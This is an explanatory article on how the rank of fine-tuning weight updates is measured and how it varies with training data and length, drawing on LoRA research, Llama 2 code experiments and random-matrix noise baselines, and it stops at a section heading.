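# How the rank of fine-tuning weight updates grows with training data and training time

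## What does the rank of a weight update measure?

Fine-tuning further trains a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Most of these numbers are stored in large rectangular tables called weight matrices. The rank of a fine-tuning update is the number of independent directions in which it changes such a matrix. A low-rank update follows a few simple patterns, even if it changes the weights by a large amount.

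Rank matters in practice because LoRA, a popular and efficient fine-tuning method, fixes a maximum rank before training starts, usually between 8 and 64. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) reported that training without such a limit produced weight updates with ranks 10 to 100 times these usual limits. The meaning of this result depends on which quantity was measured, because researchers use "rank" for several.

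### The weight update

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge general collection of text. Continued pretraining repeats this on a narrower body of unlabelled material, such as source code. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example prompts paired with the answers it should give. Instruction tuning is the general-purpose form of SFT. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and makes the better answer more probable relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a grader or a fixed rule scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

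These stages can differ greatly in how much data they use. Biderman and colleagues ran continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens, while their two instruction-tuning datasets held about 73 million and 103 million tokens.

Every stage nevertheless leaves the same kind of trace. Take a weight matrix W₀ before the stage and the matrix W in the same position afterwards. The weight update is the difference:

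ΔW = W − W₀

A weight update, ΔW, has the same shape as the weight matrix it changes, m rows by n columns. In full fine-tuning, where every weight of the model may change, each weight matrix has its own ΔW, and anyone with both versions of the model can compute it by subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones. ΔW includes only the net change, so a weight that rose during training and then fell back to its starting value has an entry of zero.

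### Rank and singular values

A ten-by-ten multiplication table is a matrix of rank 1. Every row is a multiple of the first, so twenty numbers (the row labels and the column labels) are enough to rebuild all hundred cells. The sum of two such tables, built from unrelated labels, has rank 2. In general, the rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-1 matrices that add up to it, and it can't exceed the number of rows or the number of columns.

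The singular value decomposition, a standard tool of linear algebra, finds a particularly tidy set of these tables:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each v is a direction in the matrix's input, and each u is a direction in its output. The v's are perpendicular to one another, as are the u's. The σ's are the singular values, which give the strengths of these directions in descending order. For an input x, each term multiplies the amount of x that lies along its v by its σ and adds that much of its u to the output. The exact rank of ΔW is the number of nonzero singular values.

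Exact rank is nearly useless for trained models because it counts a direction of strength one millionth the same as a direction of strength one thousand. Adding 0.001 to one cell of the multiplication table raises its rank from 1 to 2, and adding a tiny random error to every cell raises it to 10, the maximum. Real updates contain many such small contributions, some of which come from storage. Released models usually keep each weight to only eight significant bits, and this rounding adds a small noise matrix to ΔW, as Altaf (2026) points out in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*.

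In *Sparsity May Be All You Need*, Rios, Dognin and colleagues (2025) computed the exact rank of the weight updates in two public instruction-tuned models, Google's Gemma 2B and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B, after subtracting the pretrained weights from the tuned ones. In both models, every update to the feedforward layers and to the key and value matrices of the attention layers had full rank. Most of the other updates were slightly below full rank. The clear exceptions were some of Mistral's query matrices, whose updates fell up to 1,788 short of the maximum rank of 4,096, and Gemma's token embeddings, whose update had a rank of 97 out of a possible 2,048. Because exact rank is at or near its maximum for almost every matrix, it cannot distinguish one kind of training from another, so researchers use less strict measures of rank.

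### Energy rank and stable rank

The softer measures start from the energy of the update, the sum of its squared singular values:

E = σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …

E equals the sum of the squared entries of ΔW. Direction i's share of E is pᵢ = σᵢ² / E, and the shares add up to 1.

Energy rank is the smallest number of directions that together hold 90% of the energy:

energy rank = the smallest k for which p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ ≥ 0.9

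Biderman and colleagues used this measure for their 2024 finding on Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, though they describe it as the rank needed to explain 90% of the "variance" rather than the energy. The closest rank-k approximation of a matrix keeps its k strongest directions, and the squared error equals the energy of the directions it discards. An energy rank of 500 therefore means that an approximation needs a rank of at least 500 to bring the squared error down to a tenth of the update's energy.

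Stable rank compares the whole with the strongest direction:

stable rank = E / σ₁² = 1 / p₁

The textbook *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) gives the same definition and notes that the value always lies between 1 and the exact rank. The value also changes continuously with the matrix, so it suits numerical work better than the exact rank, which can jump because of an error of 0.001.

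The two measures can disagree wildly about one matrix. Suppose an update has one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1. Its exact rank is 100. Its energy is 100 + 99 = 199, of which 90% is 179.1. The strongest direction supplies 100, so another 80 directions have to make up the remaining 79.1, and the energy rank is 81. The stable rank is 199/100, or about 2. Varying the top singular value, with the other 99 held at 1, shows how each measure responds:

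| Top singular value | Exact rank | Energy rank | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 81 | 1.99 |
| 30 | 100 | 1 | 1.11 |

Stable rank drops sharply as soon as one direction stands out. Energy rank falls more gradually. With a top value of 20, that direction holds 80% of the energy, but the energy rank is still 51. It reaches 1 only when the direction holds 90%. The 90% threshold is also a convention, and with a 50% threshold the energy rank in the middle row would be 1.

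The matrix in the middle row can correctly be described as either low rank or high rank. It looks like a simple update with some clutter around it because a rank-1 copy captures half the energy, but it also looks hard to compress because a rank-16 copy captures only 58%. Most disputes about whether fine-tuning is "high rank" arise because writers have different descriptions in mind. Real updates show the same split. In an SFT update of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, Altaf found an average energy rank of 54% of the maximum and an average stable rank of under 10%. Judging whether either figure is high also requires a noise baseline, the value of the same measure on a random matrix of the same shape.

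Neither measure depends on the size of an update, since doubling every entry of ΔW leaves every share pᵢ, and so every rank, unchanged. For this reason, *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tracks both the stable rank and the total size of ΔW across checkpoints as a student model learns from a teacher's evaluations of the student's own outputs. Otherwise, a low stable rank might only mean that the weights had hardly changed.

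Energy depends only on a direction's strength in the matrix, but the direction's effect on the output also depends on how large a component real inputs have along its v. A weak direction may therefore matter a good deal if its v lies along a common input pattern, and a strong one does nothing if no input has a component along its v.

### LoRA

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, builds a limit on rank into the training method. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing each pretrained matrix W₀ and learning only a product of two thin matrices beside it:

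W = W₀ + BA

B is an m × r matrix and A is an r × n matrix. Their product BA has the full m × n shape, but its exact rank cannot exceed r, the adapter rank. B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. Adding BA to W₀ after training gives a model that runs at the same speed as the original.

Full fine-tuning of an m × n matrix trains mn numbers, while a LoRA adapter of rank r trains r(m + n). For a 4096 × 4096 matrix and r = 16, that is 131,072 numbers instead of 16,777,216, or about 0.8%. Across Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7.6 billion weights, *How Low Can You Go* (2026) reports about 2.5 million trained numbers for r = 1 and 81 million for r = 32. The saving shrinks as r grows, and for a 4096 × 4096 matrix it disappears at r = 2048, where the adapter has as many numbers as the full matrix.

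Training fewer numbers takes less memory, because the optimiser stores several extra values for each one, and it produces much smaller files. Hu and colleagues cut the file for one fine-tuned version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using r = 4 on two of the matrices in each attention layer.

### Why researchers expected low rank

The idea that a low-rank update could be enough came from research on a different quantity, intrinsic dimension. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor et al., 2018) introduced it with a toy problem in which a vector of 1,000 numbers must satisfy ten conditions: the first hundred numbers must sum to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on. The solution can vary freely in 990 dimensions without breaking any of the conditions, so the intrinsic dimension of the problem is the remaining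 10.

For a neural network nobody can work this out by algebra, so they estimated it by experiment. Put all D weights of the network into one long vector θ and allow it to move only as

θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ is the starting point, P is a fixed random matrix, and z is a short list of d trainable numbers. Then raise d until the network reaches 90% of the performance of ordinary training. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with 199,210 weights, Li and colleagues got there at about d = 750.

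Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) applied the method to pretrained language models in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. RoBERTa-Large, which has 355 million weights, needed only 207 trainable numbers to reach the 90% mark on MRPC, a task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. It needed 774 on QQP, a similar task with questions. QQP has roughly a hundred times as many training examples as MRPC, so the requirement rose far more slowly than the data, though the two tasks differ in other ways as well. The requirement also fell as pretraining went on, and it tended to be lower in larger models. They interpreted these results to mean that pretraining compresses language tasks, so that less has to be added to specify a new task when the model already contains more.

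The 90% mark is a fairly forgiving standard. If full fine-tuning gets 85% of answers right, the restricted version passes at 76.5%.

From this result, Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the change in the weights during adaptation also has a low "intrinsic rank". Their experiments fit this hypothesis. On GPT-3, with adapters on the query and value matrices of the attention layers, raising the rank from 1 to 64 moved the score only from 73.4% to 73.5% on WikiSQL, a test of turning questions into database queries, and from 91.3% to 91.4% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. When they compared a rank-8 adapter with a rank-64 adapter, the strongest directions of the two overlapped heavily but most of the others did not, and they suspected that the others were largely noise. In a footnote, they say they do not expect a small rank to work for every task, and give the example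 of adapting a model to a language absent from its pretraining.

### Few parameters and low rank are different things

A low intrinsic dimension does not imply a low-rank update. Intrinsic dimension is how many numbers training needs to adjust, while rank is a property of the resulting matrix, and a matrix that depends on very few numbers can have any rank. For example, if the random-subspace method uses d = 1 and a dense random P, the update ΔW to each weight matrix is one trainable number times a fixed random matrix. A random matrix has full rank, so ΔW has the maximum exact rank even though training adjusts only one number. By contrast, a rank-1 LoRA adapter on a 4096 × 4096 matrix trains 8,192 numbers. The 2020 experiments changed the weights through random projections similar to the random-subspace example, so they give no reason to think that the updates they found were low in rank.

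Sehanobish, Dubey and colleagues (2024) used this gap to design a fine-tuning method in *Structured Unrestricted-Rank Matrices for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*. One of its building blocks is the circulant matrix, in which every row repeats the row above it, shifted one place to the right. A 4096-wide circulant matrix takes 4,096 numbers to specify, half as many as a rank-1 adapter, and it can have full rank. In a toy test, they trained a small network on points arranged in a five-armed pinwheel and replaced its 64 × 64 hidden matrix with either a rank-1 LoRA adapter or a circulant matrix with the same number of trainable values. The circulant version did about as well as full training, while the LoRA version fit the points poorly.

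Parameter count and rank can vary separately, and Rios and colleagues think the count accounts for LoRA's performance. They trained a random selection of individual weights and froze the rest. At a density of 0.05%, or about two trainable entries per row of a 4096-wide matrix, the update can have a rank in the thousands. In a film-review classification test, the pretrained Mistral 7B reached 97.3% accuracy this way, against 97.1% for LoRA with about the same number of trained values. Full fine-tuning reached 97.4%, so the task leaves little room for rank to show an effect. Albert (2025), in *RandLoRA*, reached a different conclusion using full-rank updates built from fixed random matrices and a small set of trainable scaling factors. These updates narrowed the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning, most of all on tasks that combine images and text, so the limit on rank itself seems to have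 hurt LoRA's performance there.

The number of parameters needed also depends on the kind of training. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 parameters, shared across all the layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With reinforcement learning, the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems, rose from 76% to 91%. With SFT it rose only to 83%, and SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match the reinforcement-learning result. The researchers propose that SFT pushes the model to learn every detail of the example answers, relevant or not, while a reward carries only a few bits of information about what worked.

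All of these experiments restrict the update in advance and test whether the model still learns the task. Measuring ΔW after full fine-tuning instead shows the update that training produces without any restriction. Biderman and colleagues say that the high ranks they measured do not rule out low-rank solutions, but show that full fine-tuning does not typically find them. They add that rebuilding the weight matrix may require a higher rank than doing the task.

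## What happened to the rank as Llama 2 was trained on more code?

Biderman and colleagues first measured the weight updates in Llama 2 after 0.25 billion tokens of Python code. The updates already needed far more directions than a typical LoRA adapter has, and their rank rose further as training continued to 20 billion tokens. The high early rank is easier to quantify than the later rise.

### The training runs

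The researchers trained all of Llama-2-7B's roughly seven billion weights on up to 20 billion tokens of Python from StarCoder, a collection of openly licensed GitHub repositories in more than 80 programming languages. The model learned to predict the next token in batches of 192 sequences with 4,096 tokens each, or 786,432 tokens per batch. The longest run took about 25,400 batches and adjusted the weights once after each.

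Biderman and colleagues examined models trained on 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 20 billion tokens. Training usually ends with a cooldown, in which the learning rate (which sets the size of each weight change) falls to zero. A model saved halfway through a long run has not had a cooldown, so they did one long run and added a separate cooldown for each shorter length. To do this, they went back to the last checkpoint saved before the final 20% of that length and retrained from there with a falling learning rate. The 8-billion-token model, for instance, shares roughly its first 6.4 billion tokens with the long run and has its own cooldown over the last 1.6 billion.

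This makes the models comparable, since each has finished training. But a longer run takes more steps and has a longer cooldown, which lasts 50 million tokens in the shortest run and 4 billion in the longest. It also includes more new code, because the researchers increased the number of unique tokens instead of repeating old ones. A rise in rank along this series could come from the additional data or the additional steps, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

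The runs also differed in learning rate, which climbed to its peak over the first 1,000 batches, or about 0.79 billion tokens. The two shortest runs branched off before that peak. The first version of the paper gives a warmup of 500 batches, in which case only the 0.25-billion-token run branched off too early. Either way, part of any difference between the shortest run and the longer ones may come from the longer runs' larger steps.

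For each of the eight models, they computed the energy rank of each weight update. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, each with four attention matrices, which are 4,096 × 4,096, and three feedforward matrices, which are 4,096 × 11,008 or the reverse. The exact rank of an update to either kind of matrix can reach 4,096. Its energy rank can be at most 3,687, because that many directions would hold 90% of the energy even if all 4,096 were equally strong.

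### One matrix in layer 26

Biderman and colleagues describe the query matrix of layer 26, which helps determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Both the original matrix and the fine-tuned one need about 2,000 of their 4,096 directions to reach 90% of their energy. The update's singular values differ in overall size from those of the two matrices but fall off at a similar rate. A caption in the appendix gives a looser figure for all three, "more than 1,500", so the energy rank of this update is between 37% and about half of the maximum.

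It may seem odd that training can add an update with so many directions and leave the singular values of the matrix almost unchanged. This is possible because the update is small. A standard result in linear algebra limits how far each singular value can move:

|σᵢ(W₀ + ΔW) − σᵢ(W₀)| ≤ σ₁(ΔW)

An update can't change any singular value of the original matrix by more than the update's own largest singular value, whether the update has rank 1 or rank 4,096. A nearly unchanged spectrum therefore shows that the update is weak compared with the original weights, or at least well spread out, but gives no information about its rank.

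The strongest directions hardly moved either. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) reused code and mathematics models that Biderman's team had trained. They compared the ten strongest directions of each fine-tuned matrix with the directions of the original matrix. After full fine-tuning, almost all of them closely matched an original direction and had a similar singular value. So full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to directions that were already prominent, and those adjustments required a high-rank update.

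Biderman and colleagues link the figure of about 2,000 to a theoretical result by Yuchen Zeng and Kangwook Lee, which they summarise as showing that a rank of half the model's width is enough to approximate any transformer well. For Llama-2-7B, half the width is 2,048. The agreement is not strong evidence, because the theorem concerns how closely one model can approximate another, while energy rank describes only the numbers in a matrix. Biderman and colleagues also say that faint random noise would produce similar spectra.

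### The first checkpoint

Biderman and colleagues found the multiple of 10 to 100 already at the shortest training length, 0.25 billion tokens. They do not specify which adapter rank between 8 and 64 they multiplied, and the choice makes a large difference:

| Adapter rank | 10 times | 100 times | Range as a share of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80 | 800 | 2% to 20% |
| 16 | 160 | 1,600 | 4% to 39% |
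| 32 | 320 | 3,200 | 8% to 78% |
| 64 | 640 | 6,400 | 16% to more than the maximum |

The upper end of the last row cannot be right, since no update in this model has more than 4,096 directions. An adapter rank of 16 is the most natural choice because it is within the usual range and is the lowest rank that the researchers trained themselves. With that choice, the updates would have energy ranks between about 160 and 1,600, though these figures are converted from a rounded multiple and are not measured ranks. The layer-26 matrix's rank of 2,000 is 125 times 16, which would put it at or just beyond the top of the range. The researchers do not state which training length that matrix comes from.

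Even the low end of this range is well above what a rank-16 adapter can reproduce to the 90% standard. Energy rank only loosely bounds how much of the update such an adapter could reproduce. If an update has an energy rank of 1,600, its 16 strongest directions hold at least 0.9% of the energy, which is their share if the first 1,600 directions are equally strong, but they could hold nearly 90% if the remaining directions are very weak. The singular values of the layer-26 update fall off slowly, so the share for that matrix is nearer the lower end, but the multiple alone doesn't determine the share for the others.

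The shortest run had about 318 batches, one eightieth of the longest. Full fine-tuning evidently does not need billions of tokens to produce a high-rank update. This is the firmer of the two results, and it makes it unlikely that an update starts with a rank of 10 or 20 and reaches the hundreds only after a very long run.

Still, a quarter of a billion tokens is a lot of data for fine-tuning, more than three times the size of the code instruction dataset in the same study. These measurements don't show what the rank was after 10 or 100 batches. It may have been high from the first step, or it may have climbed steeply during the few hundred batches before the first measurement.

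### The rise after that

The rank of the updates increased as Llama 2 was trained on more tokens. Biderman and colleagues report this increase in the text and plot the rank for each layer and training length. They do not tabulate the ranks or fit a curve to the growth, so there is no published figure for how much the rank of an average matrix grew between 0.25 and 20 billion tokens, or for how much of that growth came early.

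The multiple of 10 to 100 compares the rank of the updates with that of LoRA adapters, not with their own rank earlier in training, and the results report it for the shortest run. The paper's introduction mentions the growth and the multiple in the same sentence, so a quick reader could conclude that the rank became 10 to 100 times higher during training. That would be impossible for many matrices, because an update that starts with an energy rank of 1,600 can grow by a factor of 2.3 at most before it reaches the ceiling of 3,687. An update that starts at 160 could grow 23-fold, but the researchers report no such increase.

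The energy rank can rise without training adding new directions. In the earlier example, with one singular value of 10 and 99 of 1, the energy rank was 81. If the 99 weaker values double while the strongest stays at 10, the energy rank rises to 88 because the energy is spread more evenly over the same 100 directions. The rise in Llama 2 could have happened this way, with many weak directions growing faster than a few strong ones. Finding out whether training added new directions would require comparing the directions themselves from one training length to the next.

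The rank also varied within the model. Feedforward matrices had higher ranks than attention matrices, and the first and last layers seemed to have lower ranks than the middle layers. The feedforward matrices could have higher ranks because they learn more of the new material. The study's LoRA experiments on code instructions give some independent support for this, since adapters on the feedforward matrices accounted for most of the gain. The difference could also come from shape, which affects a matrix's energy rank even when its contents are random, because the feedforward matrices are more than twice as large as the attention matrices. The difference between layers is harder to explain by shape, because a given type of matrix has the same shape in every layer.

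These results come from a single series of models, with one fully fine-tuned model for each training length. The researchers did not repeat the series with a different random ordering of the data, so the normal variation between runs is unknown. They also used only one optimiser, LionW. Apart from a small decay term, LionW changes every weight by the same amount at each step, and the gradients determine only whether a weight goes up or down. AdamW, which is more common, also adjusts the step size for each weight. The optimiser might affect the rank, but the code experiment has no AdamW run for comparison.

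### Mathematics and instruction data

Biderman and colleagues chose continued pretraining on code for this analysis because LoRA and full fine-tuning differed drastically there. That choice made sense for explaining the difference, but a high rank was also most likely to appear there, so the result is weaker evidence about cases where the two methods differ less.

The spectra they present are all from code, although the heading of their analysis refers to "code and math". They also trained Llama 2 on up to 20 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, but they report no measurement of the rank of those updates. The pages contain a lot of ordinary English, which is closer than code to the model's pretraining data. The researchers suggest that a smaller shift of this kind explains why low adapter ranks worked better for mathematics in their instruction-tuning runs. If the size of the shift also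 affects the rank of the updates, those from mathematics could be lower in rank than those from code, but they could also be just as high.

The study also has no evidence on the rank of updates from instruction tuning. In the final version of the paper, Biderman and colleagues note that they analysed only continued pretraining and that updates from instruction tuning might be lower in rank. The first version, from May 2024, lacks this warning. In both versions, the abstract introduces the two kinds of training together, then reports updates with 10 to 100 times the usual adapter rank without saying which kind produced them. Readers could easily assume that the figure applies to instruction tuning.

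The length of training gives no strong reason to expect a much lower rank. The shortest run on raw code took 318 batches, which is between the 193 for one pass through the code instruction dataset and the 386 for two. The material is very different, though. The instruction data consists of programming questions with answers, a narrower kind of text than whole repositories. The researchers also used a learning rate five times as high for the instruction data.

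Anyone with enough computer memory could fill these gaps, because Biderman and colleagues have released the fully fine-tuned models for code and mathematics, as well as the instruction-tuned ones after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 passes through the data. The instruction-tuned series would be especially useful because the dataset stays the same while training gets longer, so if the rank rose there too, new data could not be the cause.

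### High rank found, low rank not excluded

Even for code, the measurements describe only the solution that full fine-tuning reached, and others may have lower rank. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model with matrices 768 wide, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They computed the effective rank of the updates, another soft measure, which depends on how evenly the singular values are spread. It was consistently above 400 with full fine-tuning. Yet a LoRA adapter of rank 1, which has only one direction per matrix, reached 86.8% accuracy, against 87.5% for full fine-tuning.

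That was an easy classification task, and the weight updates from training on 20 billion tokens of Python may not compress in the same way. Biderman and colleagues trained adapters of up to rank 256 on the same code, but they remained less accurate than full fine-tuning. This suggests that a very low-rank solution is unlikely for code, but it doesn't rule one out, because training can fail to find the best solution an adapter's rank allows.

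## How do these ranks compare with random noise?

A matrix of random numbers has no pattern to compress, so its rank is high by any measure. The rank of an update is therefore hard to interpret without a noise baseline. A short calculation gives a baseline energy rank of about 2,090 for the square attention matrices of Llama-2-7B. Biderman and colleagues found a rank of about 2,000 in their layer-26 matrix.

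### The energy rank of a random matrix

If the entries of a large n × n matrix are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation c, its singular values follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, a 1967 result in random matrix theory. They spread between 0 and 2c√n, so each one equals 2c√n sin θ for some angle θ between 0 and π/2.

According to the law, the density of directions at angle θ is (4/π) cos² θ. A direction at that angle has an energy of c²n × 4 sin² θ, and the average energy of a direction is c²n. Adding up directions from the weakest to the strongest gives two running totals:

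share of directions below θ = (2θ + sin 2θ) / π

share of energy below θ = (2θ − ½ sin 4θ) / π

Both totals reach 1 at θ = π/2. Energy rank leaves out the weakest directions, which together hold 10% of the energy. The cutoff is therefore the angle where the second total equals 0.1, which is θ ≈ 0.407. A singular value there is about 40% of the largest one. The first total is 0.49 at that angle, so energy rank leaves out 49% of the directions and counts the remaining 51%. In a matrix 4,096 wide, that is about 2,090 directions.

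The stable rank is the energy of the whole matrix, c²n², divided by the energy of its strongest direction, 4c²n, which gives n/4, or 1,024. Neither result depends on c, the size of the random numbers.

A rectangular matrix has a higher noise value. For Llama 2's 4,096 × 11,008 feedforward matrices, the same law gives an energy rank of about 2,900 and a stable rank of about 1,580. Shape alone could therefore make the energy ranks of feedforward updates about 800 higher than those of attention updates.

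The layer-26 query update has an energy rank of about 2,000, only 4% below the noise value. If its true rank is nearer the looser figure of 1,500, it is 28% below. But the pretrained query matrix, which the model depends on, also has an energy rank of about 2,000, so a matrix full of learned structure can evidently have an energy rank close to the noise value.

The noise baseline also lowers the realistic limit on how much the rank can grow. An update with an energy rank of 1,600 would reach the noise value after growing by just 31%, whereas 2.3-fold growth is possible in principle.

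Biderman and colleagues based their remark about faint random noise on a test with two random 1,000 × 1,000 matrices. They divided every entry of one by ten, added it to the other, and found that both matrices and their sum had high rank. The test does not compare the update with noise, so it cannot show whether the update has a few unusually strong directions.

### Five measures of the same updates

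Altaf made that comparison for two small open models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Hugging Face's SmolLM2-360M, after full fine-tuning of their attention and feedforward matrices. The instruction-tuning runs made three passes through 10,000 examples, with under two million tokens per pass. As a baseline, Altaf subtracted one random initialisation of each model from another, which gives a pure noise matrix for each weight matrix. For every matrix shape in Qwen, the stable ranks of these noise matrices differed from the theoretical values by at most 0.01 times the maximum rank.

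Altaf applied five measures to each update, including energy rank and stable rank. The threshold count is the number of singular values that are at least 1% of the largest. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, after dividing each by their sum. The participation ratio is 1/(p₁² + p₂² + …), where each p is a direction's share of the energy. In the earlier example, with one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1, the threshold count is 100, the effective rank 88, the energy rank 81, the participation ratio 4 and the stable rank 2.

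The instruction-tuning updates gave these averages, as a percentage of the maximum rank:

| Measure | Qwen update | Qwen noise | Gap | SmolLM2 update | SmolLM2 noise | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 97.3% | 99.6% | 2% | 95.1% | 99.6% | 5% |
| Effective rank | 81.6% | 92.8% | 12% | 75.5% | 90.8% | 17% |
| Energy rank | 54.1% | 71.6% | 24% | 43.9% | 65.9% | 33% |
| Participation ratio | 38.1% | 75.4% | 49% | 14.5% | 66.8% | 78% |
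| Stable rank | 9.7% | 43.6% | 78% | 2.5% | 35.4% | 93% |

The gap is how far the update's rank falls below that of noise. It widens down the table because each measure depends more on the strongest directions than the one above it. Across all the ordinary fine-tunes in the study, energy rank was 24–35% below noise and stable rank was 78–94% below.

How different the Qwen update looks from noise depends heavily on the threshold used to count rank. With a cutoff at 1% of the largest singular value, the update reaches 97% of the maximum rank and noise reaches 99.6%, so Altaf at first took fine-tuning to be almost indistinguishable from noise. With a cutoff at 10%, the update falls to 79% while noise falls only to 96%.

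The same problem affects a well-known result about reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reported average update ranks of 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum for four models trained with reinforcement learning or preference optimisation, and concluded that these updates span almost the whole space available to each matrix. But they give no value for noise, and Altaf got 99.6% for pure noise, within their range, using a similar kind of count. One would expect similar figures from almost any matrix that is not deliberately made low in rank.

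### A few strong directions and a long tail

The measures disagree because the first few directions in each update are much stronger than the rest, but most of the energy is in a long tail of slowly declining singular values. In the Qwen instruction-tuning update, the strongest direction holds 4.2% of the energy on average, compared with 0.6% in noise. In SmolLM2 it holds 8.3%, compared with 0.5%. Removing the strongest direction from the Qwen update raises its stable rank only to 12.6%, still far below the value for noise, so the low stable rank doesn't depend on one outlier.

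A few strong directions can greatly lower the stable rank while barely changing the energy rank. For example, adding ten equally strong directions to a random 4,096-wide matrix, so that together they hold a fifth of the total energy, lowers the stable rank from 1,024 to 50, because each holds 2% of the energy. Reaching 90% of the total energy still requires most of the random part's energy, so the energy rank only falls from about 2,090 to about 1,950. An energy rank of about 2,000 in Llama 2 is therefore compatible with pure noise, but also with a handful of directions that are much stronger than the rest.

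*Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes a similar shape, called "Bulk+Spikes", in the full weight matrices of trained networks. The bulk follows the law for random matrices, and the spikes are a few values well beyond the range that law predicts.

In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) compared the update to one 8,192 × 3,072 feedforward matrix in Llama-3.2-3B with random noise. They estimated the strength of the noise from the update's median singular value, then set a cutoff slightly above the largest singular value that noise of that strength should have. Of the update's 3,072 singular values, 30 exceeded the cutoff and the other 3,042 were at or below the theoretical maximum for noise.

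Abro and Tahir also report a 93.1% match between this update and the random-matrix law. Their score is 100 minus the largest gap, in percentage points, between the cumulative distributions of the actual and predicted singular values. Like the threshold count, the score gives every direction equal weight, so thirty directions out of 3,072, or 1% of the total, can barely affect it however strong they are. Removing them raised the match only to 94.0%.

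One explanation is that the tail of the spectrum is a by-product of training on small random batches, which adds fluctuations that nothing in the training objective removes. That may be right, but the singular values alone can't establish it. They measure the strength of each direction but not where it points, so a useful change and a random one can have identical singular values.

Measuring an update's effect on the model's output is a more direct test. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, took a small step along the update from each stage of training, measured how much the model's next-token probabilities shifted, and divided this by the shift from a random change of the same size. The ratio was above 5 for two released SFT stages and ranged from about 400 to 23,000 for preference optimisation, so these updates are far from random in their effects, whatever their tails look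 like. For two long stretches of pretraining, the ratio was just below 1, so their accumulated changes had no more effect on the model's predictions for the text Shiromani used than random changes would have had.

### The same shape without instructions

Any difference from noise could come from training in general rather than from what the model learned. Altaf tested this by training the same two models on Wikipedia articles, on Python code, and on the same Wikipedia articles with the words in each document shuffled. The optimiser settings and number of training tokens were the same as for instruction tuning.

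Two further runs used direct preference optimisation (DPO). Both started from the instruction-tuned Qwen model and used the same 10,000 pairs of answers, but in one, Altaf swapped the better and worse answers in a random half of the pairs, leaving no overall preference to learn.

| Matrix | Qwen energy rank | Qwen stable rank | Qwen top direction's share | SmolLM2 energy rank | SmolLM2 stable rank | SmolLM2 top direction's share |
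|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction update | 54.1% | 9.7% | 4.2% | 43.9% | 2.5% | 8.3% |
| Wikipedia update | 53.1% | 9.3% | 4.0% | 42.5% | 2.0% | 9.6% |
| Code update | 54.3% | 9.4% | 3.8% | 43.2% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| Scrambled-word update | 44.0% | 4.2% | 9.0% | 27.5% | 0.9% | 21.0% |
| DPO update | 53.6% | 5.3% | 5.8% | – | – | – |
| Half-swapped DPO update | 53.7% | 5.5% | 5.7% | – | – | – |
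| Pretrained weights | 59.0% | 17.8% | 2.2% | 56.2% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Noise | 71.6% | 43.6% | 0.6% | 65.9% | 35.4% | 0.5% |

Instruction tuning does not give an unusually high or low stable rank in either model. On Qwen, the stable ranks for instructions, Wikipedia and code differ by less than half a percentage point. On SmolLM2, the differences are larger than those between repeated runs, but instructions fall between Wikipedia and code. The code runs took fewer steps because Python files are long, but longer code runs with matched steps gave a result even further from the instruction result.

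The updates from the two DPO runs also have similar rank, although only one run taught the model anything about preferences. On held-out pairs, the model trained on real preferences favoured the better answer 65% of the time, while the model trained with half the pairs swapped did so 51% of the time, which is about chance.

Scrambled text produced the most concentrated updates. A model can learn little from it beyond how often each word occurs, so the update may mainly push the model towards common words. Altaf tested this on Qwen and found that the strongest directions of the instruction and code updates also lined up with word frequency in the later layers, so the greater concentration from scrambled text remains unexplained. It does show that a more concentrated update doesn't necessarily contain more useful learning.

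The kind of training data has a clearer effect on where the strong directions point. Altaf compared the 16 strongest output directions of each update, using a score that is 1 for identical sets. Qwen runs on the same kind of data, with different random seeds and samples, scored 0.26 to 0.32. Runs on different kinds of data scored 0.20 to 0.22, and random directions would score about 0.04. The updates therefore share more of their strong directions than independent noise would, even when the kind of data differs, and they share the most when it is the same.

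A low stable rank is still weak evidence that an update is meaningful. The pretrained weights also have a much lower stable rank than noise, and so does the difference between two unrelated models. Altaf found such a case by accident, when two public OLMo 2 checkpoints from the Allen Institute for AI turned out not to share a starting point. Their difference had a stable rank of 7.7%, compared with 33.6% for noise, so it looked just like a real update.

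### Thirteen released updates

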